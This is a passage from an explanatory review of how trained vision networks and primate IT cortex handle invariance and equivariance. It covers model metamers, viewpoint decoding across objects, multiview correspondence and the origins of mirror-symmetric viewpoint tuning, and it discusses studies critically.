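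This method may be easier than a crosscoder to adapt to snouts. *M* could represent one step of lengthening, since the fit doesn't require the steps to return to the starting point. The autoencoder would learn a code for the dog that stays the same at any snout length, using a medium snout as the standard version. This would still require edited images of dogs. The method also assumes that the same linear rule applies to every input, which is in doubt for snouts.

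### Recovering an invariance from the output

*LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) searches a trained network for smooth transformations that leave its output unchanged, without requiring them to be specified in advance. It describes each transformation by its generator, a small table *h* that gives the direction in which every point starts to move.

For a rotation of the picture, *h* has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). It moves the point one unit to the right of the centre upward and the point one unit above the centre to the left. Other tables stretch or shear the picture. To find an invariance, the method calculates how much each pixel affects the output and how the pixel would change if the picture started to move according to *h*. If the network is invariant to that movement, these effects add up to zero on every image. This gives one equation per image with the four entries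 of *h* as unknowns, and a standard calculation finds the table that best satisfies all the equations.

Moskalev and colleagues looked for learned invariances in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits at any angle. Their method recovered rotation from both a two-layer and a six-layer network, but the two-layer network's version was noisier and included some scaling and shearing. Across networks of different sizes, more accurate ones tended to be more invariant, but the correlation was moderate.

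The search is limited because four numbers can describe only linear movements of the image plane. Moskalev and colleagues imposed this restriction because the full space of possible symmetries is so large. Even with only linear changes, letting each pixel's change depend on every pixel would give 784², or 614,656, unknowns for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels. They also acknowledge that the method can't handle transformations that aren't group actions, so it can't recover snout length or a category swap from photographs.

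### Pictures with the same activations

An invariance need not come from a transformation that someone could write down. The maximum of the four curve detectors stays at 0.9 when the curve makes a quarter turn, but it is also 0.9 for the activations (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1), which no quarter turn of that curve produces. Testing only quarter turns would miss the many other changes that leave the maximum the same.

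Image networks discard much more than this. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. ResNet50, a common convolutional network, reduces these to 2,048 numbers just before it computes the category scores, so many different pictures must produce nearly the same response.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated model metamers and showed them to people. A model metamer is an image that produces almost the same activations as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network. The term comes from research on colour vision, where metamers are lights that look identical despite having different mixtures of wavelengths.

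To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a network's activations for a photograph at one stage, started from random noise, and adjusted the pixels until the noise produced matching activations. The method resembles feature visualisation, but the target is the whole response to one photograph instead of a high activation in one neuron. Once the activations match at one stage, they also match at every later stage, because the later stages receive no other input. The researchers accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of random pairs of photographs matched each other, and the network gave both images the same label.

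People then sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The first experiment had 22 participants and used five networks, and the second had 21 participants and used five networks trained on larger datasets. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the last stages, where many of the images looked like noise. The participants' mistakes on these late-stage metamers had no reliable pattern.

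The same thing happened with networks trained without labels, and with networks trained on pictures whose textures had been altered to encourage reliance on shape. Adversarial training helped more. It makes small changes to the training images that are designed to fool the network, and teaches the network to give the correct label anyway. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise, but still harder to recognise than photographs.

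Other networks couldn't recognise most late-stage metamers from standard networks either. Sets of metamers that other networks recognised more easily were also easier for people to recognise. This suggests that many of the invariances are peculiar to one network and not necessary for recognising objects. People might have peculiar invariances too, but nobody can sample them because that would require access to a brain's internal responses. Feather and colleagues doubt that such invariances are unavoidable, because adversarial training and certain changes to the networks' design reduced them substantially.

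The noise-like images differ from rotated or long-snouted ones because each metamer comes from a separate search. A rotation applies one rule to every photograph, but the pixel changes that turn one dog into its metamer may not preserve the network's response to another dog. Any network is invariant to the group of all exchanges between images that share a response, but describing that group would mean listing which images produce which response.

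These results also make feature visualisations harder to interpret. Feather and colleagues left out the constraints that make such pictures look natural, because those constraints hide the strange images that a network treats as equivalent. When they added a preference for smooth images, people recognised more of the metamers, though still fewer than they recognised from adversarially trained networks. A picture of a short-snouted dog may likewise be clear partly because of the visualisation method.

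### Later work on metamers

Later papers have varied the method. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) uses several networks together to generate metamers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends it to networks that process points and the links between them.

In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) reversed the procedure by starting from a photograph instead of noise and changing it until people began to notice. They used an adversarially trained ResNet50 to choose three directions of change in each of three layers. Participants briefly saw the original and the changed image, then a third image identical to one of them, and reported which one it matched. The size of the next change depended on their answers.

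People were less sensitive to changes based on the early layer than to changes based on later ones. Kamao and colleagues interpret this as worse agreement between people and the network in early visual processing, but Feather and colleagues found the largest discrepancies at late stages. The two results may be compatible, because Feather's participants named an object's category while Kamao's judged whether two images looked different. Kamao and colleagues also used only one network and discarded position information when summarising its responses.

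One could start with a picture of a short-snouted dog and adjust its pixels until a layer responds as it does to a long-snouted one. If the snout still looked short, that wouldn't show that the layer is insensitive to snout length. Tiny pixel changes can sometimes make a network respond to one object as if it were another, so the layer might respond strongly both to real differences in snout length and to these nearly invisible changes.

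A safer search would adjust the measurements of a three-dimensional model of a dog instead of the pixels of an image. The experimenter could look for combinations of changes to snout length, ear size and head width that leave a layer's response almost unchanged, without having to guess the combinations in advance. Every result would still be a recognisable dog. If a combination also had little effect on the response for breeds left out of the search, it would be a previously unnamed invariance that is easy to describe.

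## Do trained networks respond to viewpoint in the same way for every object?

Viewpoint is easier to test than snout length, because researchers can render a three-dimensional model of an object from any direction. They have used these images and ordinary photographs to support three different claims about networks. The first, decoding, is that a researcher can work out the camera's position from the network's activations. The second, robustness, is that the network still recognises the object after the camera moves. The third, equivariance, is that the same rule converts the network's response to one view into its response to another for every object.

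A network can be robust and easy to decode without being equivariant. Imagine a layer that describes each picture with two numbers. One number identifies the object and stays the same from every side. The other works like a dial that changes as the camera moves around the object. Two such networks might give these dial readings:

| Camera position | Mug, both networks | Chair, network A | Chair, network B |
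|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| 90° | 90 | 180 | 210 |
| 180° | 180 | 90 | 300 |
| 270° | 270 | 270 | 30 |

Both networks recognise the mug and the chair from every side, and someone with this table can work out the camera's position from the dial. In network A, moving the camera from 0° to 90° adds 90 to the mug's reading but 180 to the chair's. These changes could be looked up separately for each object, but that wouldn't work for an object missing from the table, such as a teapot. In network B, every quarter turn adds 90 for both objects, with 360 counting as 0, so the dial is equivariant. But someone who learned to read the dial from mugs alone would be wrong by 120 degrees on every chair.

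Papers use "equivariance" for more than one of these claims. For example, *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) uses it for a model's ability both to recognise that two pictures have the same content and to name the transformation between them. This usage combines robustness with decoding.

### Twenty objects from fifty directions

Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024) looked for both decoding and equivariance in *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*, a short conference paper also titled *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex*. They took 20 objects from a large collection of three-dimensional models and rendered each from 50 camera positions spread roughly evenly over a sphere, which gave 1,000 images.

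They ran the images through seven networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG19, Inception v3, which is a successor to InceptionV1, ResNet18, ResNet50, ResNeXt50 and a vision transformer) and examined four layers of each. They also showed every image to one monkey ten times, for 150 milliseconds each time, while electrodes recorded from two parts of its inferior temporal cortex (IT).

Linear classifiers identified the object and its category well above chance from activations in both the networks and IT. For viewpoint, the researchers predicted each of the camera's three coordinates from a weighted sum of the activations. When they split the images at random into training and test sets, most of the networks' features predicted the viewpoint substantially above chance. When they held out every image of one object and fitted the weights on the other 19 objects, no network did better than chance.

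With the random split, the training set contained other pictures of each test object, often from only about 30 degrees away. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that the networks contain viewpoint information specific to each object, but none that carries over between objects. Network A would produce the same two results.

Unfortunately, network B might produce them too. Predicting the camera's position for a new object requires the objects' fronts to face the same way, and the paper doesn't mention aligning them. Even if all the objects stand upright, a chair's model might face the starting camera while a car's model faces sideways. Some objects, such as vases, have no front at all. Predicting the turn between two views of a held-out object would be a fairer test, because it doesn't require knowing where the object's front is.

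The researchers also measured how much a network's response to each object differed between every pair of viewpoints, averaged these differences over the 20 objects, and checked whether they were larger for viewpoints further apart. For most networks, the response differences matched the true distances between viewpoints no better than raw pixel differences did. Within each object, this comparison doesn't require a shared front, but averaging over objects still assumes that camera position 7 means something similar for all of them.

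### Looking for a rotation inside the response

Even if most of a response has nothing to do with viewpoint, a small part of it might track the camera's position exactly. This part would be a subspace, meaning a few weighted combinations of the neurons considered on their own. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for three combinations that vary like the coordinates of the camera's position on a sphere. If the front view gave (1, 0, 0), for example, the side view might give (0, 1, 0) and the back view (−1, 0, 0). Each quarter turn of the camera would also rotate this vector by a quarter turn.

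Write *r*ᵢ for the response to view *i*, and *P* for the table of weights that reduces the 29 recorded neurons to three numbers. If *R*ᵢⱼ is the rotation that carries the camera from position *i* to position *j*, the condition is

*R*ᵢⱼ *P* *r*ᵢ ≈ *P* *r*ⱼ

The camera positions determine the rotations, so only *P* can vary. The researchers adjusted *P* to minimize the average error over all 50 × 50 pairs of views. *P* has 87 weights, and 50 views provide only 150 coordinates to match, so they repeated the search with the views shuffled.

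The three directions in which the neurons' responses varied most showed no equivariance, since they predicted one view from another no better than shuffled views did. The optimised subspace did better than its shuffled version, so IT contains some viewpoint structure. But the same search found about as much viewpoint structure in a late layer of AlexNet, and more in AlexNet's earlier layers and in the pixels, after the researchers reduced each of these to 29 numbers.

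The result for the pixels is understandable because pictures from neighbouring camera positions look alike, so some weighted sums of their pixels change smoothly as the camera moves. A network would get this structure from its input without learning anything about three-dimensional objects. AlexNet's later layers lose some of it on this measure, which makes sense because the network has to give the same label to every view of an object.

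The search also fitted a separate *P* for each object, to allow for object-specific equivariance. It therefore tests whether the responses to one object follow the geometry of the camera, but not whether different objects share a rule. Only the held-out prediction of viewpoint tested something shared between objects, and it assumed a common front. Together the results are good evidence that these networks have no simple viewpoint scale that applies to every object, but weaker evidence that they have no common rule for a turn.

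The evidence also comes from only 20 objects, one monkey and 29 neurons. As of October 2026, no fuller version of the paper appears to have been published.

### Turned or mirrored?

All seven networks learned from category labels, which do little to make a network encode viewpoint. Many newer networks learn in other ways. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) compared four families of vision transformer. One, from Google, learned from category labels. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned, without labels, to give similar outputs for differently cropped and altered versions of the same picture.

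The researchers adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people see two pictures and decide whether they show the same object turned around or an object and its mirror image. Their versions used strings of characters, figures built from five to nine cubes, and tabletop scenes with three to six pieces of fruit. They generated 20,000 pairs for each of seven variants. For every layer of every network, they trained a small additional network to decide from the layer's responses to the two pictures whether the object was turned or mirrored.

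When two cameras viewed block figures from the same height, every network did better than chance in at least one layer. When the heights could differ freely, only the largest DINOv3 showed any success, in layers 18 and 19. The label-trained transformers generally did worst. Accuracy tended to peak in the middle layers and fall towards the end, so testing only the final layer could miss much of what a network represents about viewpoint.

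This is evidence of decoding. The small network could learn its own way of comparing responses from thousands of examples, and it didn't have to use a fixed rule for each turn. The researchers held out pairs for testing, but the paper describes no separate set of test objects. The fruit came from a pool of only 20 items, so the same pieces must have appeared in both training and test pairs.

Mason and colleagues come closer to testing equivariance when they plot the responses to one block figure as it turns through 360 degrees. In layer 16 of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, the responses form a smooth ring ordered by angle, while in layer 3 they do not. As with a turning curve, a closed loop is expected because the figure returns to its starting view. The neat ordering in later layers is more interesting, but a ring for one figure doesn't show that responses to other figures follow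 the same rule.

### A shared front for 200 categories

Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet3D*, relied on human judgment to decide which side of an object is its front. They collected photographs of more than 86,000 objects in 200 categories, and 30 annotators marked the objects' orientations. The researchers aligned the categories by shared parts, similar shapes and common knowledge. For example, the wheels of ambulances and forklifts point the same way, and a refrigerator's front is the side people usually call the front.

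They then trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to read the orientation from each network's summary of the image, without changing the network. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 30 degrees of the true orientation. After excluding categories with unreliable annotations, they had results for 189:

| Network | What it learned from | Correct orientation |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Altered versions of the same image | 56.3% |
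| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of images | 46.6% |
| DINO | Altered versions of the same image | 42.0% |
| MiDaS | Estimating depth | 40.5% |
| CLIP | Captions | 39.7% |
| DeiT III | Category labels | 36.6% |

A rotation picked at random would be correct less than 1% of the time, but always guessing the most common orientation would do better, because people photograph most objects upright and from a few favourite angles. DINOv2's accuracy also varied widely by category, reaching 75.3% for furniture and 74.7% for vehicles but only 23.5% for sports equipment.

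MAE came second here, yet Mason and colleagues found that it failed their mental rotation task in every layer. The probe and the comparison network need different information. Recognising a car's front in a photograph may take only headlights and a windscreen, whereas telling a block figure from its mirror image requires knowing exactly how its blocks are arranged in space. A good decoding score on one task is therefore weak evidence of how regularly a network represents viewpoint in general.

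These probes were tested on the same categories that they had learned from. For a stricter test, Ma and colleagues trained complete pose-estimating models on 63 categories and tested them on the other 137. A ResNet50 got 37.1% right. The same kind of model got 53.6% when its training included the test categories. Knowledge of orientation therefore carried over to new categories in part, and very unevenly:

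| New categories | Trained on other categories | Trained on these categories |
|---|---|---|
| Sports equipment | 51.7% | 65.2% |
| Work equipment | 40.9% | 58.5% |
| Vehicles | 36.7% | 56.5% |
| Furniture | 35.6% | 52.4% |
| Electronics | 30.1% | 49.2% |
| Household items | 28.1% | 45.8% |
| Musical instruments | 11.8% | 26.0% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that such models rely on parts that categories share, so that wheels learned from cars help with fire trucks. This would explain transfer between similar objects without a rule that applies to all objects. It may also explain part of the contrast with Jagadeesh and colleagues, whose 19 training objects might have had few parts in common with the twentieth. The pose models were also trained with orientation labels and an agreed front for objects, which the earlier networks lacked. The 37.1% therefore shows what a network can learn when it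 is taught orientation, but it doesn't show that recognition training produces the same ability.

New camera positions can be as difficult as new objects. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) compares probes of viewing direction within, near and outside the range of directions used to fit them. For DINOv2, the error outside the range was less than three times the error within it for images of spheres, but about 45 times for images of cylinders. A probe can thus be very accurate in the middle of its range without learning a rule that holds outside it.

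### The same point from two cameras

Vision transformers also produce a separate feature for each patch of the image, and these can change predictably with viewpoint even if the summary of the whole image doesn't. When a camera moves around a mug, the rim appears at a different place in the picture. If the rim's feature moves with it and otherwise stays the same, the feature map follows the mug's surface, much as a convolution's feature map shifts when its input does. With the mug, though, the distance each point moves depends on its depth.

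*Multiview Equivariance Improves 3D Correspondence Understanding with Minimal Feature Finetuning* (You, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "equivariance" in this sense. The researchers rendered 1,000 objects from 42 directions each, took the feature at a point in one view, and found the most similar feature in another view. The error is the distance between that match and the point's true position in the second view. They also tested 1,000 real objects. DINOv2 and a close variant matched points better than MAE, CLIP and a transformer trained on labels did. Networks with lower errors were also better at estimating an object's pose, tracking points in videos and matching parts of different objects, although five networks is a small sample for establishing a correlation.

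The researchers then fine-tuned the networks by briefly training them further. Each step used two views of one rendered object and made the features of matching points more similar. After 10,000 steps, the share of poses that DINOv2 estimated to within 3 centimetres and 3 degrees rose by 9.58 percentage points on a set of 40 household objects. Its accuracy at matching parts of different objects rose by 5.06 points. The test images came from other collections, including real photographs, so the improvement carried over to objects outside the fine-tuning set, though the researchers did not systematically hold out categories.

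One training step on one pair of views produced about half of the gain in pose estimation, 4.85 points. Training worked even when the only object was an untextured hemisphere. This seems too little material to teach a network how objects look from behind, so DINOv2 probably already contained most of the necessary information. Some of the gain may be unrelated to viewpoint. The researchers added a layer that mixes neighbouring patches, and the fine-tuned features were less noisy and had smoother edges, which would help with matching in any pair of pictures.

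In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested seven networks without any additional training. They used videos of real objects in 15 categories, such as sofas, toilets and toy dragons, and chose frames at 15-degree intervals from 0 to 90 degrees. They stored labelled patches from some angles in a memory, then labelled each patch from the remaining angles using the 30 stored patches most similar to it.

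The score for a category is the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap, divided by the total area that either covers, so a perfect outline scores 1. In the easiest condition, the memory held views at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. In the hardest, it held only the view at 0 degrees:

| Network | Four stored angles | One stored angle |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 |
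| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 |

DINOv3 lost very little when only one angle was available. TIPS, which was trained on both images and text, lost almost a third of its score and was the only network whose performance dropped by more than 10% between neighbouring angles. In this test, Lilova and colleagues held out angles but not categories. The test measures robustness, because a patch feature that stayed exactly the same from every side would do best, yet carry no information about the camera. A feature could also do well by encoding colour or texture, since a patch of green floret probably looks like broccoli from any direction.

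Recent work suggests that training on several views of the same scene improves these local features considerably. *DINOcular* (2026) reports better matching after such training, most clearly when the viewpoint changes a lot. *DDMS* (2026) transfers features from a multi-view network to one that receives single images, then uses them to locate the camera. On ScanNet, a collection of indoor scenes, DINOv2's features located the camera to within 10 centimetres and 10 degrees for 15.1% of test images, and the new features did so for 65.9%. On ETH3D, another collection, the figure rose from 16.7% to 49.0%. These gains imply that ordinary training on single images leaves a good deal of regularity unlearned, at least in a form that simple matching can use.

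### Size and position before rotation and viewpoint

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes an early experiment with 64 rendered objects, which suggested that networks might cope with changes of viewpoint as well as people do. A later study contradicted this. It tested eight networks, including Inception v3, that typically classified 70% to 80% of standard ImageNet photographs correctly, but their accuracy dropped dramatically for slightly unusual views. In *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation make* (2016), turning objects in depth made recognition harder for people than any other change, and networks had similar difficulties.

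Transformations are hard to compare fairly, because turning a car by 75 degrees changes its picture far more than shifting it slightly. In *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, Ratan Murty and Arun (2017) matched transformations by how much they changed the pixels. They turned ten objects in depth by 30 and 75 degrees and summed the pixel changes, then resized, shifted or rotated the flat picture until the total change was the same. On average, a 75-degree turn in depth matched a flat rotation of about 40 degrees or a reduction to 71% of the original size.

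They recorded from 127 IT neurons in two monkeys and checked whether each neuron kept its preferences, such as responding more to a dog than to a shoe, when the objects changed size or position, or rotated in the picture or in depth. For the smaller changes, all four transformations gave similar results. For the larger ones, about 42% of neurons kept their preferences significantly when size or position changed, and 28% when the object rotated in the picture or in depth.

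The researchers also trained a classifier to identify objects from the neurons' responses to the original pictures, then tested it on the larger changes. They repeated this for three groups of four objects, so guessing would be right 25% of the time:

| Objects | Size | Position | Flat rotation | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different kinds | 82% | 66% | 50% | 43% |
| Four animals | 52% | 55% | 49% | 32% |
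| Four cars | 43% | 43% | 32% | 29% |

Tolerance also developed in roughly this order over time. With all ten objects, the classifier's accuracy peaked after about 100 milliseconds for size, 120 for position, and later for flat rotation and viewpoint, which did not differ significantly in timing. Ratan Murty and Arun (2015), in *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, had already found that IT neurons respond at first to viewpoint and later to the object regardless of view.

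In the fifth convolutional block of VGG-16, a network trained to recognise objects, tolerance to size and position was stronger than tolerance to flat rotation and viewpoint, which is similar to the order found in IT. Raw pixels and a model of early visual cortex did not show the IT order, so the way the pictures were matched can't easily explain it. VGG-16 processes a picture in a single pass, so it has no counterpart to the timing seen in IT. Ratan Murty and Arun think the shared order reflects how difficult the transformations are to compute, but they tested only one network of this kind.

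Tolerance scores for single neurons can't show whether the neurons form an equivariant family or respond to viewpoint with no regular pattern. Each of InceptionV1's curve detectors would look intolerant of rotation if scored alone, even though together they form an equivariant family. Low tolerance to viewpoint in IT or VGG-16 could come from a similar family, and finding out would require looking for a pattern across the whole population of neurons.

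Tolerance in IT may also depend on experience with particular objects. *View-invariant object representation in anterior and posterior inferotemporal cortex* (Okamura, Fukano and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which single IT neurons tolerated rotations of 30 to 60 degrees for objects that the animals had learned to discriminate or associate across views. This looks more like learning each object from several sides than applying one rule to all objects.

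Other evidence suggests that IT keeps structured information about how an image has been transformed, rather than discarding it. *Contrastive-Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning Improves Alignment with Primate Visual Area IT* reports that networks predict IT responses better when their training encourages them to keep this information too. Tolerance can also be selective. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* describes units that respond similarly to the left and right profiles of a face.

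## Can reflection symmetry explain viewpoint tuning?

A neuron has mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning if it responds differently to different views of an object, but about equally to views that are mirror images of each other. For example, it might respond strongly to the left and right profiles of a face and weakly to the front. Such a neuron is invariant to reflection but not to viewpoint. Reflection rearranges an image's pixels by a fixed rule, while no general rule gives the pixel changes when a head turns in depth. Reflection, a classical symmetry, might therefore explain part of the neuron's response to turning in depth, a non-classical transformation.

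Early recordings showed this tuning in a few neurons in monkeys. In 2010 Freiwald and Tsao found that it was common in AL, one of the areas of IT that respond mainly to faces. In the earlier areas, ML and MF, neurons respond to a face seen from a particular direction. In AL, a neuron that responds to one profile usually responds to the other as well. In the last area, AM, neurons respond to a particular person's face from almost any direction.

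An earlier review, *Representational geometry*, suggested that the brain produces mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning by pooling mirror-symmetric features. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi et al., 2024) turns this idea into a derivation and tests it on trained networks.

### From a turned head to a mirrored picture

The first step is geometry. Suppose a perfectly symmetric head faces the camera under even lighting. A picture of the head turned 45 degrees to the left is then the mirror image of a picture of it turned 45 degrees to the right. With *x*_θ for the picture at angle θ and *R* for mirroring,

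*x*_−θ = *R*·*x*_θ

The second step assumes that the network's feature maps are equivariant to reflection, so that mirroring the picture mirrors each map:

*f*(*R*·*x*) = *R*·*f*(*x*)

The third step is pooling. If *h* takes the average or the maximum of each map, the result doesn't depend on where in the map the activity is, and mirroring the map changes nothing. Putting the steps together gives

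*h*(*f*(*x*_−θ)) = *h*(*R*·*f*(*x*_θ)) = *h*(*f*(*x*_θ))

Take a feature that responds to noses in profile, pointing either way, and a map with two rows of three positions:

| View | Top row | Bottom row | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left profile | 0.8, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.3, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Front | 0.0, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Right profile | 0.0, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.3 | 0.2 |

The average is the same for both profiles and lower for the front view. This pattern, called mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning, depends on both equivariance and pooling. If the feature responded only to noses pointing left, it would not be equivariant, and its map for the right profile would be nearly empty. If the next neuron received input only from the left column instead of the average, it would get 1.1 from the left profile and nothing from the right profile.

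Some networks have separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing objects, as InceptionV1 does for dog heads. Mirroring the picture moves activity from one detector's map to the other's, so averaging each map separately isn't enough to make a later neuron respond the same way to both pictures. The neuron must also give the two maps equal weight.

### Nine kinds of object

Farzmahdi and colleagues rendered 25 objects in each of nine categories. They showed each object from nine directions, from one profile to the other in steps of 22.5 degrees, giving 2,025 grey images with matched brightness and contrast. For each object and each network layer, they made a 9-by-9 table of the differences between the layer's responses to every pair of views, measured as 1 minus the correlation between the two responses.

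Their index is the correlation between this table and its left-right mirror image. It compares *D*(*j*, *k*), the difference between views *j* and *k*, with *D*(*j*, *k*′), where *k*′ is the mirror image of *k*. If a layer responds identically to mirrored views, its response to the front-left view differs equally from its responses to the left and right profiles, and the index is 1. If the responses keep growing further apart as the head turns, the index is negative. The researchers left out the front view because it is its own mirror image and would raise the index.

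In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the results depended on the shape of the object:

| Objects | Planes of symmetry | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools, animals | One | Below 0.1, some negative | Above 0.6 |
| Cars, boats | Roughly two | High from the first layer | High |
| Fruits, flowers | None obvious | Low | Low |

The jump for faces and chairs comes at the first fully connected layer, where each neuron can receive input from every position in the preceding maps. Cars and boats score highly much earlier because their front and back halves also look alike. A car seen from the side is roughly its own mirror image, so its two side views are similar even before the network processes them. Fruits and flowers look much the same from all around, so there is little viewpoint tuning to measure. These explanations are the researchers'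 interpretations of the results.

In an untrained AlexNet, the index stayed roughly constant from layer to layer. The researchers also tested six other convolutional networks:

- VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, trained on ImageNet
- VGGFace, trained to identify people
- EIG, trained to recover the shape and texture of a face from a picture
- HMAX, a shallow model of visual cortex

In each convolutional network, the index peaked at or around a fully connected or average-pooling layer. A vision transformer did not show this pattern. This fits the pooling explanation, although a transformer differs from a convolutional network in many other ways.

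A more direct test replaced AlexNet's first fully connected layer with an average over each feature map. The index hardly changed, so the symmetry doesn't require a special pattern of learned weights in that layer. The preceding maps must already be close to reflection-equivariant.

Equivariance to reflection can be measured by mirroring an image, running the network, and correlating the resulting feature maps with the mirrored maps of the original image. In the trained AlexNet, this score rose through the convolutional layers. It was highest for left-right mirroring, lower for upside-down flips and lowest for quarter turns. The untrained network scored higher than the trained one in the first layer, because its random filters had no strong orientation, but lower in the last. The increase with training was just as clear on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it didn't depend on the rendered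 objects. The score may understate equivariance, since it counts only features whose own maps flip and misses activity that moves to a different feature with the mirrored orientation.

### Mirrored sevens

Why would training produce reflection-equivariant maps? Photographs might simply contain many mirrored shapes, or the labels might reward a network for ignoring the difference between left and right. Farzmahdi and colleagues separated these explanations by training one small network on each of four collections and then testing all four on the rendered objects:

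| Training images | Label of a mirrored image | Mirror-symmetric tuning for faces |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs of animals and vehicles | Same category | Considerable |
| SVHN, photographs of house numbers | No mirrored images added | Very low |
| SVHN with half the images mirrored | Same digit | Similar to CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN with half the images mirrored | One of ten new categories | Low |

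The last two networks were trained on the same images, but one was trained to label a mirrored 7 as a 7 and the other to put it in a separate category. Only the first developed strong mirror-symmetric tuning, which is good evidence that the labels matter and not just the images. The CIFAR-10 network was trained without added mirrored copies, so it learned the symmetry from ordinary photographs and their labels. Repeating the training with different random starting weights would show how much the results vary.

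Two of the networks responded similarly to mirrored views of a face, although none of these datasets has a category for human faces. This is possible because reflection changes every image by the same rule. A feature trained on house numbers to respond to both a shape and its mirror image can also respond to both the outline of a nose and its reflection.

The digit experiment also shows that only the test object has to be symmetric, because turning an asymmetric object doesn't mirror its picture. The training objects can be asymmetric, like a 7, as long as they keep their labels when mirrored.

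Another experiment used, for each of the 225 objects, an AlexNet unit with strong mirror-symmetric tuning. The researchers covered random parts of the picture to find which pixels affected the tuning most. Keeping only those pixels preserved the tuning, and greying them out destroyed it. In a related test on groups of units, moving the important patches to random places left most of the tuning intact. The units therefore seem to respond to local features such as a wheel or a nose, and to depend little on how the whole object is arranged. InceptionV1's dog-head circuit, by contrast, appears to depend on where the parts of the head are.

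When researchers compared AlexNet with Freiwald and Tsao's recordings from monkeys, the brain areas ML and MF most resembled the last convolutional layers, while AL most resembled the first fully connected layer. They then split each layer's response into a part that stays the same when the image is reflected and a part that changes. The first part accounted for nearly all the resemblance to AL. The network and AL therefore have similar patterns of response, but they might produce them by different mechanisms.

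### What the reviewers questioned

The paper's published reviews contain two objections that affect how to read these results. In one, a reviewer argued that the new index made the results harder to compare with earlier work, which had scored a network by comparing its table of differences with an idealised table for perfect mirror symmetry. The reviewer also noted that VGGFace had scored much lower in that earlier work.

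Farzmahdi and colleagues replied that an idealised table includes assumptions unrelated to mirror symmetry, such as how much a network's responses to two people's faces should differ. Two networks that each respond identically to mirrored views could match the table to different degrees, but the new index would be 1 for both. They agreed that VGGFace had a low value, and suggested that training on identity alone had made it less sensitive to viewpoint. In VGGFace, responses to two views of one face differed by 0.70 on average, and responses to two faces in the same view by 0.84. In VGG16, the figures were 0.93 and 0.58, so viewpoint affected its responses more than identity did.

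The reply answers the objection to the index fairly well, but a high value still doesn't show strong viewpoint tuning, because a correlation ignores the size of the differences. The researchers expect an index near zero when a layer ignores viewpoint, because only noise would remain. But in a network without noise, tiny differences between views could still form a symmetric pattern and give a high index.

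The other objection was that mirror-symmetric units might exist before training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found an average of about 250 face-selective units among the 43,264 in the last convolutional layer of AlexNets with random weights. They also reported mirror-symmetric units in random networks. Farzmahdi and colleagues repeated the analysis and confirmed that such units occur, but found that the original criterion also accepted many units with asymmetric tuning. Under a stricter criterion, the first fully connected layer had more than twice as many mirror-symmetric units after training as before.

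Random weights can be fairly symmetric by chance, so it isn't surprising to find a few such units. The stronger evidence for learning comes from whole layers, where the index for faces depends heavily on training. Training seems to greatly strengthen a symmetry that a few units have from the start and spread it to others.

### Weights that are even or odd

An earlier explanation relies on a particular learning rule. Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning*, modelled neurons that watch a face turn from one profile to the other. Each neuron multiplies the picture *x* by its weights *w* to get a response *y*, then changes its weights by Oja's rule:

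Δ*w* = α(*xy* − *y*²*w*)

Here α sets the speed of learning. The first term strengthens connections from inputs that are active when the neuron responds, and the second stops the weights from growing without limit. Under this rule, the weights converge to the first principal component of the pictures, which is the pattern along which the pictures vary most. Variants of the rule yield further components.

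If the face is symmetric, the mirror image of every picture is also in the sequence. Leibo and colleagues prove that the principal components must then be either even, meaning that mirroring leaves the weights unchanged, or odd, meaning that mirroring reverses their signs. Roughly, this is because mirroring the whole set of pictures gives the same set back, so the main patterns of variation must also survive mirroring. A picture with just two pixels shows why this matters:

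| Weights | Response to (0.9, 0.2) | Response to (0.2, 0.9) | Squared responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even: (1, 1) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 and 1.21 |
| Odd: (1, −1) | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.49 and 0.49 |
| Neither: (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.81 and 0.04 |

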